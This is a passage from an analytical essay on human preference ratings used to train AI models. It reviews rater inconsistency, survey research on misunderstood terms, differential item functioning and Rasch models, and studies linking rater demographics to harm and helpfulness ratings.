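Invariance doesn't require groups to agree. If people in one country really think less of reply B, they have lower values of ξ and will give it lower scores, but the equation can still hold. Groups with different values differ in their underlying judgements, whereas different received meanings lead groups to turn the same underlying judgement into different scores. Researchers can't observe ξ directly, so they have to estimate it from answers to several related questions. Wu, Li and Zumbo warn that comparability should "never be naively assumed" without evidence, whether the groups are countries, men and women, or the same people at different times.

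Invariance is also defined across groups, but received meanings may vary within them. If half the raters in every country take "helpful" to mean complete and half take it to mean kind, the distribution of scores for a given ξ is the same in every country. Invariance then holds across countries even though many raters misunderstand the question. So a failure of invariance would support the third premise, which links received meanings to background, but a pass wouldn't refute the second premise, that received meanings differ.

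### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking people the same thing twice can show which of their answers are unsteady. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score replies from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same rater had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

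These numbers are hard to interpret as rates of self-contradiction. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the reply was different, and a rater can reasonably score two different replies 15 points apart. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In an appendix, the rate is 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of 43,933 pairs.

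The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of them. In one of those four pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. By a stricter count, 11.6% of the 673 cases were strongly inconsistent, meaning that the rater either scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart or scored the prompt that should have been more harmful more than 15 points below the other. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

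One researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, including the two reactor prompts. Raters scored the reactor prompts 79.6 and 64.7 on average, so many raters may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't. Across all three pairs, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, so most raters were fairly steady when the request stayed the same.

### Sorting the contradictions by hand

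Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types, and recommend treating each differently. Developers should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, and interpret constructed preferences (judgements built on the spot) with caution. Measurement artefacts, which include slips and confusion about the task, call for a better questionnaire or better screening. Only genuine preferences should serve as ordinary training data. The researchers then classified the 44 PRISM cases by hand:

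| Type | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9.1%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

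The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the table can't show what share of ratings in general are non-attitudes, as they acknowledge. They also couldn't observe what raters were thinking. They classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. All 18 cases of small talk came out as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their scheme, but the result follows largely from how they sorted the cases.

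Other explanations fit some of the same scores. A person who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may have no opinion about greetings, or may have moved the slider carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but someone who passes a check can still slip later. Context could also explain some changes, as when one rater gave 100 and then 50 to the same reply to a thank-you for advice. The researchers matched the message, the reply and the model, but the earlier conversation may have differed, and the rater may have liked the advice less the second time.

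The Kanye West case shows how the categories overlap. The researchers suggest that the rater saw the neutral answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If so, her idea of a good reply changed between ratings, which means that a person who forms judgements on the spot can interpret "good" differently each time.

### Consistency and strictness

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters were more lenient. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

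inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

The random sets had as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts.

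If that pattern reflects real inconsistency, developers can't rely on errors to cancel out, because these errors mostly go in the same direction. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, and prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. The second rater looks far less consistent, but she may be distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones. She also gives lower scores on average, 60 against 96. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from strict raters' scores bunching at the top of the scale.

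In a simulation with panels of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Not all of these changes are due to inconsistency, because two random halves of the raters would also disagree about some borderline prompts. A stricter label is also not necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting raters would improve a reward model.

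### A steady rater with another meaning

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean complete will pick the list for the bereaved user both today and next month. She will also pick it if the replies appear in the opposite order or the user words the question differently, and she will choose the same way for a widower asking about a pension. She therefore passes all four consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, which compare answers over time and across wordings, orders and related items. They say that such checks cannot detect raters like her. Her preferences are genuine, but they are about a different quality from the one the developer intended.

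Repeating questions can help to separate noise from settled judgements, but it can't separate differences of meaning from differences of values. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean kind and another consistently takes it to mean something else, removing inconsistent raters would keep both. The remaining data would contain fewer guesses and slips, but these two raters would disagree as much as before. To tell differences of meaning from differences of values, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical methods such as differential item functioning, which checks whether matched people from different groups answer the same question differently.

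## How far the received meaning departs from the intended one

Researchers can measure how often people misread a word only if they know what its author meant. Misreadings are therefore easier to measure in government surveys than in preference data. Developers rarely publish what they mean by "helpful", but government statisticians write long definitions of the words in their surveys, because an unemployment rate depends on what counts as work.

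Conrad and Schober (2005), in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, quote a telephone interview in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent did any work for pay last week. The respondent, who seems to work at a school, explains that school is out but the pay still arrives. The interviewer replies "it's your call" and takes the answer as a yes, though by the survey's definition it should have been a no. She was doing exactly what her training required, because standardised interviewers read every question word for word and leave its interpretation to the respondent, so that everyone hears the same question. Anthropic's raters had much the same freedom of interpretation in 2022.

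### Half bathrooms and cigarettes

In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober ran a laboratory experiment to measure how much this freedom reduces accuracy. They gave people fictional floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, then had Census Bureau interviewers telephone them and ask 12 questions from government surveys. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew the right answer to every question.

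Half the questions clearly fitted the facts. For example, a respondent asked how many half bathrooms a house has might see a small room with a toilet and a sink, which clearly counts as one. In the complicated version, the room had only one fixture. The official definition requires two, so the room doesn't count, but few people would know that.

Eleven interviewers read out the questions and gave no definitions. Another eleven could explain the terms in their own words whenever they thought it would help. The table shows how often respondents gave the officially correct answer:

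| Type of interview | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 97% | 28% |
| Flexible | 98% | 87% |

The average accuracy of 28% is surprisingly low, since people who guessed on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. It suggests that most people settled on the same wrong answer, probably because they relied on the word's everyday meaning. The researchers designed the complicated cases to fall near the edge of a definition, so the result doesn't mean that people misunderstand most survey questions.

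Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal such a mistake. If 28% of people answer a yes-or-no question correctly and 72% incorrectly, two people picked at random give the same answer about 60% of the time (0.28² + 0.72² ≈ 0.60). If only 10% answer correctly, agreement rises to 82%. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the data had improved. Drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that AI developers routinely treat agreement as evidence that labels are correct, when it shows at most that they are repeatable.

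Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning*, used a national telephone sample to find out how often complicated cases come up in real life. They interviewed 227 people twice, a week apart, about their housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardised. In the second, 11% of answers changed if the interview was standardised again, compared with 22% if the interviewer could explain the terms. The purchases people listed after the interviewer could explain terms were also much more likely to fit the official definitions. In a later review, they estimate that people's circumstances were complicated in this sense about 11% of the time, though the rate varied from one concept to another.

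Defenders of standardised interviews worry that an interviewer who explains a question may also steer the answer. In the laboratory, interviewers who gave explanations got something wrong in 7% of cases, and more than half of the respondents in those cases still answered correctly. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found better answers in a national face-to-face survey too, and people's answers didn't depend much more on who interviewed them. The larger drawback is time, as the median laboratory interview grew from about three and a half minutes to eleven and a half.

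These experiments infer misunderstandings from wrong or changed answers. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) also asked people how they had understood the questions. In 131 interviews about tobacco, people answered ordinary survey questions, explained what they had taken terms such as "smoking" and "every day" to mean, and then answered the questions again with standard definitions. Given the definition, 12% changed their answer about whether they had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. Conrad and Schober report that some people had counted cigars, pipes or marijuana, while others had left out cigarettes that they hadn't bought themselves or had only taken a puff of.

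People can misunderstand a question and still answer it correctly. In an analysis of 125 respondents, more than 59% of interpretations differed from the official definition in at least one respect, but only 45% of those misunderstandings came with an unreliable answer. Someone who wrongly counts cigars as cigarettes will still answer correctly if she has never smoked a cigar. Similarly, a rater who thinks length is part of helpfulness will pick the better reply whenever it is also the longer one. It is hard to tell from her choices how she understands "helpfulness" until she rates a pair in which the shorter reply is better.

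### People who don't notice the misunderstanding

Giving people access to a definition helps only if they realise that they need it. Even in the flexible telephone interviews, respondents asked for help with fewer than half of the complicated cases, and interviewers had to volunteer the rest. Conrad and Schober then moved the questions to a computer, where people could click to see a definition. People looked up definitions in 83% of complicated cases when the instructions told them to do so to be sure of understanding correctly, but in 23% when the instructions said only that definitions were available.

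The researchers suggest that people answering a questionnaire have little reason to doubt they understand a familiar word, and that a misunderstanding harms the researcher more than the respondent. To test this, they gave other people a practical task that depended on the same word. For example, to look up the rent for a house, a person had to know whether a den used as a bedroom counted as a bedroom. People doing the task looked up definitions in 48% of complicated cases, about twice as often as people answering a survey.

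In another experiment, participants were asked how many people live in a house. They looked up the full definition 25% of the time, but 43% of the time when the question included an instruction to count live-in servants. The instruction didn't apply to the household they were asked about, but it seems to have made them realise that "live in" might be complicated.

Raters are in much the same position as survey respondents. They rarely see how their choices affect a model, so a misunderstanding has few consequences for them unless a reviewer catches it. OpenAI's first raters could ask about hard cases in a chat room, but a rater who is sure she knows what "helpful" means has no reason to ask about it.

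### From "bedroom" to "helpful"

Most of this research concerns questions about facts and behaviour, for which an official definition can supply a right answer. Conrad and Schober say that interpretations of the terms in opinion questions vary at least as much. They worry that opinion surveys partly measure how people understand the words instead of what they think. They are also unsure whether an interviewer could explain the terms without influencing the respondent's opinion.

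Words that describe character are closer to "helpful". Psychologists use "agreeable" and "conscientious" as technical terms, and their questionnaires amount to written definitions. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Judith Hall reports that she and her colleagues asked over 400 people what behaviour would lead them to apply each of five such words to someone, then compared the answers with four commonly used questionnaires.

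The most common answers matched the questionnaires well. For example, participants described agreeable people as friendly, kind and compassionate. But they also often described them as weak-willed or eager for approval, which the questionnaires don't include. They didn't mention trust or modesty, which are part of agreeableness in the questionnaires. For "conscientious", they added kindness to the planning and attention to detail that psychologists mean by the word.

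People may leave trust or modesty off a list because it didn't occur to them, so the omissions don't prove that they would reject either as part of agreeableness. The extra items are better evidence that people understand the word differently. If a developer asked raters to reward agreeable replies, some might mark down a reply for giving in too easily, and others for agreeing at all. The results also fit Rast's idea that nearly everyone shares a word's core meaning but people disagree around its edges.

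None of this shows how often raters misread "helpful". A direct test could copy the design of the tobacco study. Developers would write down what they count as helpful. Raters would judge some pairs of replies, report what they had counted as helpful, and then judge the same pairs again with the developers' definition in front of them. A control group would judge the pairs twice without the definition, to show how many choices change anyway. The survey results make it likely that this test would find a gap between what developers mean and what raters understand, mostly in borderline pairs. The size of the gap would depend on how often those pairs occur.

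### How researchers locate a misunderstanding

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone a question and then finds out how she reached her answer. She may think aloud while answering, or the researcher may ask afterwards what she took a particular word to mean. The researcher can then see where her explanation differs from the intended definition. According to Schaeffer and Presser, the survey researcher Belson used an early version of the method. They add that people interpret not only the words of a question but also why someone is asking it and what kind of answer would be acceptable. A rater who suspects that the developer wants shorter replies may pick reply B for the bereaved user even if she would have said in conversation that reply A was more helpful.

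Cognitive interviews are slow, so researchers use statistical methods for larger groups. One method uses anchoring vignettes, which are short invented cases that everyone scores alongside the real one. Suppose one rater gives 4 points to a sample reply that the designers wrote to be mediocre, 7 to one written to be excellent, and 5 to the real reply. Another rater gives the samples 2 and 5, and the real reply 3. The raw scores for the real reply differ by two points, but both raters placed it a third of the way from the mediocre sample to the excellent one, so they probably agree about the reply and use the scale differently. This reasoning assumes that both raters see the samples the same way. They don't if one of them cares about a quality that the designers didn't consider when writing the samples.

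*Some Important Issues in Questionnaire Development*, an article by a director of Statistics Canada, says that words take on different shades of meaning among regions, social classes and age groups. Researchers who suspect this of a particular word can test it with a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which takes people from different groups who gave similar answers to related questions and compares their answers to a question containing the word.

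Suppose 100 raters in each of two countries say whether reply B, which offers condolences and one first step, is helpful. They also answer several narrower questions, such as whether the user could act on the reply today and whether the assistant should send it. The researchers use those narrower answers to separate raters with a low opinion of the reply from those with a high one.

| Opinion of reply B on the narrower questions | Country 1: called it helpful | Country 2: called it helpful |
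|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| High | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All raters | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The countries differ by 36 percentage points overall. Part of this is a difference of opinion, since more raters in country 2 had a low opinion of the reply. If country 2's raters had answered at country 1's rates, half of the 60 with a low opinion and 80% of the 40 with a high opinion would have called the reply helpful, for a total of 30 + 32 = 62. Country 1's total was 68, so differences of opinion account for 6 points. The remaining 30 points are a difference between raters who had judged the reply alike on everything else, which is differential item functioning (DIF).

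The analysis doesn't show why raters in country 2 use "helpful" differently. They may reserve the word for complete answers, or they may care about formality, which none of the narrower questions covered. Researchers would have to interview some of them to find out. The analysis can also miss DIF if raters in country 2 understood the narrower questions differently too, because it matches raters on their answers to those questions.

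Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimate how people answer many questions at once. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to ratings of hateful comments:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

On the left, p_k is the probability that a rater gives answer k, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the answer one step below. On the right, θ (theta) is how hateful the comment is, and δ (delta) is how hateful a comment has to be before people agree with this question, so δ is larger for "calls for genocide" than for "is disrespectful". The rater's own threshold is α (alpha), which the authors call her severity, although a higher value makes her less ready to call anything hateful. The extra threshold for moving up to answer k is τ_k (tau).

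For a yes-or-no question with δ = 1 and τ = 0, and a comment with θ = 2, a rater with α = 0 has log-odds of 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, or a 73% chance of saying yes. A rater with α = 2 has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance. In this model, two raters can therefore differ in their answers about the same comment because their thresholds differ. Under the model's assumptions, a rater's threshold raises or lowers her answers to every question alike. If people in one group say yes to a single question much more often than their other answers predict, that question shows DIF.

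Sachdeva and Boudol compare nine language models with the 11,143 people who rated a collection of 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The comparison matters for AI feedback, where models do the rating. The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but the language had to be much stronger before the models rated a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide.

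The models' high agreement on the violence question was again misleading. They scored 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but the thresholds between the answers were out of order, so "agree" and "strongly agree" didn't reliably mark successive steps towards violent language.

### Rewriting definitions after talking to raters

Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, used some of these methods on evaluative words, to label comments on news sites for qualities such as respect, compassion and moral outrage. In a pilot study, 40 online workers applied the researchers' definitions and agreed poorly, with alpha between 0.09 and 0.25 depending on the quality. After the researchers refined the definitions, agreement improved for almost all the qualities in a second pilot, with alpha between 0.12 and 0.43. Agreement was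 still low for some qualities, and because there was no control group, better definitions may not explain the whole improvement.

The researchers then hired a small group of raters through a staffing agency. They held a half-hour cognitive interview with each candidate, who explained her labels aloud, and trained the raters in three 90-minute group sessions. During training, the researchers found that individual raters understood the qualities in real comments differently from the definitions they had been given. The researchers revised the definitions and finalized them before the main work began. In later weekly meetings, they could see from the agreement scores which qualities caused the most trouble, but they had to talk to the raters to find out why.

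The project shows that a gap between intended and received meaning can remain after designers provide a definition, and that closing it sometimes means changing the definition rather than correcting the raters. The raters had noticed problems that the designers had missed, so the designers changed their wording and, to some extent, what they were asking for. Under Coyne's scheme, they treated the raters' interpretations as evidence about what the definitions should be.

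### What raters counted as unsafe

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied a much larger and more varied group. They showed 637 people images that a model had generated from prompts designed to get around safety measures. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 of the 1,000 images, chose a reason such as violence or stereotyping, and could leave a comment.

The 5,372 comments show that raters disagreed about which qualities are relevant to safety. Some treated a distorted face as a technical flaw, while one thought a distortion in another image was a sign of pain. Many judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions were to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is".

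One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint that looked like blood. Most raters who gave a reason cited violence, but four said that the image wasn't harmful. One commenter pointed out that the description said paint, and another that people who hadn't read it would see blood. The two commenters seem to have agreed about what the picture showed, but to label it, they had to decide whether to judge what it depicts or what a viewer would think it depicts.

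Nobody had to comment, and a third of the raters never did, so the comments can't show how common each interpretation was. The researchers also had no chance to ask follow-up questions. They do have scores from everyone on one point that instructions often leave open, which is whose harm counts. Each rater said how harmful she found the image and how harmful others would find it. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 4, were:

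| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Every group thought that others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The increase ranged from 0.14 points for Black raters to 0.39 for Latinx raters, so the differences between groups depended on the question. Black raters' average was 0.39 points above white raters' when people answered for themselves, but only 0.19 above when they answered for others. The difference between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08.

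If the instructions had asked only how harmful an image was, each rater would have had to choose whether to answer for themselves or for others. If all white raters had answered for themselves and all Black raters for others, the averages would have been 0.70 and 1.23, a difference of 0.53. If each group had made the opposite choice, the averages would have been almost equal, at 1.04 and 1.09. Real raters would make a mixture of choices, but a difference between groups on an unclear question could partly reflect how they understood it.

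Asking about others is clearer but still somewhat ambiguous, because the researchers didn't say who the others were. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the groups imagined different people or made different guesses about how the same people would react. They did rule out one simple explanation for the gap between the two scores, that people react more strongly to images of their own group. When they removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, women's scores still differed from men's by nearly as much.

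One image went against the general pattern. Its prompt included a racial slur against Black people, and every Black rater called the image safe while everyone else called it unsafe. Wang and colleagues suggest that social experience matters in such cases. But this is only one image, and if its raters were spread evenly across the five ethnic groups, only about six were Black.

### Working back from choices to criteria

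Most preference datasets contain no comments or interviews. Researchers can still look for patterns in the choices and ask which criteria would explain them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, did this for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and for PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset from Peking University. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a list of principles. They used 21, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech".
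2. For each pair of replies, ask a language model, GPT-4o, which reply fits each principle better, or whether the principle favours neither.
3. Sort the pairs. In some, every principle that has a preference favours the same reply. In others, principles conflict, or none favours either reply.
4. Compare the results with the raters' choices. When two principles conflict, the one that favours the chosen reply counts as the winner.

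The researchers turn these wins into a weight for each principle, using the same logistic function that reward models use to score replies. If "avoid racism and sexism" has a weight one point higher than "be helpful", the model predicts that the first principle wins about 73% of the conflicts between them.

Principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. In Anthropic's data, the raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. This ranking makes sense for data about harm, and suggests that the raters as a group broadly understood what Anthropic wanted. Reward models that the researchers trained on the data had fairly similar priorities.

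The raters also often chose against the principles. When all the principles that distinguished between two replies favoured the same one, Anthropic's raters picked the other 28.9% of the time. Raters in the Peking University data did so 14.4% of the time for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare the process to a "kangaroo court".

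The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The raters never saw the 21 principles, so they can't have misapplied them. They may have relied on a reasonable standard that isn't on the list, or made mistakes. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their raters on about 37% of comparisons, so a rate of 28.9% isn't surprising for these data. The comparison also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between the replies, it went against the supposed consensus less than 1% of the time, because it was mostly agreeing with its own judgements. DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of the Anthropic cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. These rates are lower than the raters' rate, which could mean that people choose more erratically than models, or that the models share an understanding of the principles that Anthropic's raters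 didn't.

A fixed list of principles can also omit the criterion that raters used. Buyl and colleagues mention attempts to learn the principles from the raters' choices. This avoids the need for a list, but qualities often occur together. If complete replies are usually long, "prefer the complete reply" and "prefer the long reply" will predict almost the same choices, and only pairs in which the shorter reply is more complete can show which principle raters followed.

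Even if a criterion predicts every choice a rater makes, it doesn't show what she thought the word meant. Like the consistency checks Ghafouri and colleagues describe, it can't distinguish a rater who understands the word differently from one who has different values. To find out, someone would have to ask the rater, or show her a definition and see whether her choices change.

Buyl and colleagues also combine everyone who rated a dataset into a single "human annotator". Like a single reward score, this makes two groups that firmly disagree look the same as general uncertainty. To find such groups, researchers need to know who made each choice and have enough choices from each person to see a pattern.

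## Which backgrounds and dispositions go with different ratings

Several datasets now record who gave each rating, so researchers can test the third premise, that differences in ratings correlate with raters' backgrounds and dispositions. Most of these datasets contain only ratings and some facts about the raters, so they can show that two groups rate differently but not why.

### Habitus and group averages

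Someone who says that background matters may mean only that groups differ on average. For example, 60% of raters in one country might pick the full list for the bereaved user (reply A), compared with 50% in another.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had a stronger sense of "disposition" in mind. He used the word *habitus* for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their position in society. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to raters' work. In its paraphrase, a habitus consists of durable principles that organise what people do and how they picture it, and it determines what is thinkable in a given society.

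Suppose one rater grew up in a family that routinely dealt with banks and lawyers. She finds a list of documents obviously helpful, and it may not occur to her that anyone could find it daunting. Another rater, whose parents dreaded official letters, sees the same list as more demands and picks reply B, which offers condolences and a single first step. Neither is thinking about social class, and each would probably react the same way to replies about tax or hospital appointments.

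If this picture is right, a rater's leanings should last, affect how she judges many kinds of reply, and come from her social position. A gap between two countries' average ratings doesn't establish any of this, because it could arise just from one country's raters happening to be older.

Smart and colleagues object to the common assumption that raters are interchangeable. They are also wary of the categories that most studies use to tell raters apart, such as the ethnic groups on a census form, which they compare to maps that leave out most of the landscape. When a study finds that ethnicity or education predicts little, a defender of habitus can therefore reply that these categories measure social position poorly. That reply implies that better measures would predict ratings better, a claim that still needs evidence.

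### Few raters and many ratings

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) of the University of Michigan published POPQUORN, one of the first large attempts to link ratings to several kinds of background at once. For one part of it, they asked 262 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, to rate how offensive they found Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated about 50 comments.

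Women and men gave the comments almost the same offensiveness scores. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher and white raters scored them 0.10 points lower. People over 60 tended to find the comments more offensive than middle-aged people did. Pei and Jurgens reported that the differences by race and age were statistically significant, and warned that software trained on white people's scores might underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people.

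Their analysis allowed for the fact that some comments are more offensive than others, but it didn't allow for some raters being stricter than others. If one rater is strict, all 50 of her scores will be high. Those scores say a lot about her and much less about her ethnic group, yet the analysis treats them almost like scores from 50 different people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, ran the analysis again, first as before and then with an adjustment for each rater's own level:

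| Compared with Asian raters | Difference in points | Standard error, no adjustment for raters | Standard error, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.18 to +0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic | −0.41 to −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| White | −0.11 to −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

In the new analysis, the differences hardly changed, but the uncertainty about them more than tripled, and none of the group effects remained significant. For Black raters, the plausible range is from about 0.13 points below Asian raters to 0.50 points above. The groups may still differ, but a sample of 262 people, of whom probably only a few dozen were Black, is too small to tell.

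*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, has a similar weakness. Raters in India and the United States judged a chatbot's last reply in each of 990 conversations, answering 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation with "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The researchers ran the study twice, four months apart, with 96 raters each time.

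Forty people rated each conversation, instead of the usual three to five. On about a quarter of the conversations they split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. In these cases, a panel of three could have favored either side, perhaps even unanimously.

To compare groups, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of raters' answers. They recorded each answer in three positions, one for each option, so the 24 questions make 72 positions and a single disagreement changes two of them. The average distance was 0.030 between two American raters and 0.064 between two Indian raters. If those numbers are shares of the 72 positions, two Americans disagreed on about one of the 24 questions and two Indians on just over two. Women's ratings resembled one another and differed significantly from men's.

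These distances measure how much the members of a group agreed with one another, not whether Indian raters were stricter or more lenient than Americans. The smaller of the two recruitment pools included fewer than 12 Indian men, who disagreed with one another on more than four questions in 24 and raised the averages for both Indians and men. This subgroup can't explain the whole gap between the countries, because other Indian subgroups also disagreed among themselves more than most American ones did. The paper's abstract also mentions significant differences between the pools, but those differences weren't significant in the results section.

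### Which traits went with harm ratings

PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistency, has much more detail about its raters. To create it, Li, Mire and colleagues (*PLURIHARMS*, 2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, most of them borderline. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and everyone rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children was the example for 100. Participants also answered questionnaires about their values, moral outlook and empathy.

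People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion didn't predict ratings by themselves.

All the traits together explained very little of the variation in ratings:

| Information used to predict ratings | Share of variance explained |
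|---|---|
| Rater's traits | 2.3% |
| Rater's traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

Li and colleagues reply that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation is between prompts. A trait that makes someone stricter about everything can't explain why a prompt about self-harm scores higher than one about school records. If differences in overall strictness made up 10% of the total variation, traits that explained 2.3% of the total would account for almost a quarter of those differences, which is respectable for a few questions about someone's life.

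Some traits mattered mainly in combination with others. Political differences in ratings were larger among raters who had experienced toxicity, and the link between a caring, open-minded outlook and harm ratings was stronger among more educated raters. Some traits affected ratings of only certain prompts. Ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics each changed how much a rating rose when a prompt involved possible harm to a child, though the effects were small.

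The problem that Maurer and colleagues found in POPQUORN may affect these results too. Li and colleagues describe an analysis of traits that adjusts for the prompt but not for the individual rater, and all 15,000 ratings come from 100 people. If the few participants with postgraduate degrees happened to be lenient, education would look important. Group differences also vary between studies. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Black raters found images more harmful than white raters did. Black raters also gave higher scores in POPQUORN, but ethnicity by itself had no effect in PluriHarms. Women gave higher ratings than men in PluriHarms and in Wang and colleagues' study, but not in POPQUORN.

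### Many raters and one comparison each

HUMAINE, a project that ranks chatbots, has the opposite design. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three turns, they chose a winner or a tie on each of four qualities and overall. Each comparison therefore produced five judgements, and the total of 119,890 works out to about one comparison per person, so no strict or eccentric individual can have much influence.

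Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

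Some of this movement is chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in score could move them several places. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, and a simple win rate based on so few could easily be off by seven or eight percentage points. Petrova and colleagues' statistical model reduces this noise by pooling information across groups. The remaining noise should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so the larger shifts by age are probably real.

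The cause of these differences is less clear. Participants picked their own topics, so younger and older people may have tested the models on different tasks. If younger people asked for jokes and older people asked about pensions, they could rank the models differently even if they agreed about what makes a good joke or good pension advice. The researchers also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that it matters who does the rating.

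Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues call trust, ethics and safety ambiguous, which may explain the ties. Another possible reason is that most everyday conversations give people little to judge safety by. Either way, everyday conversations are poorly suited to identifying groups that understand "safe" differently.

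### Why a real difference can predict so little

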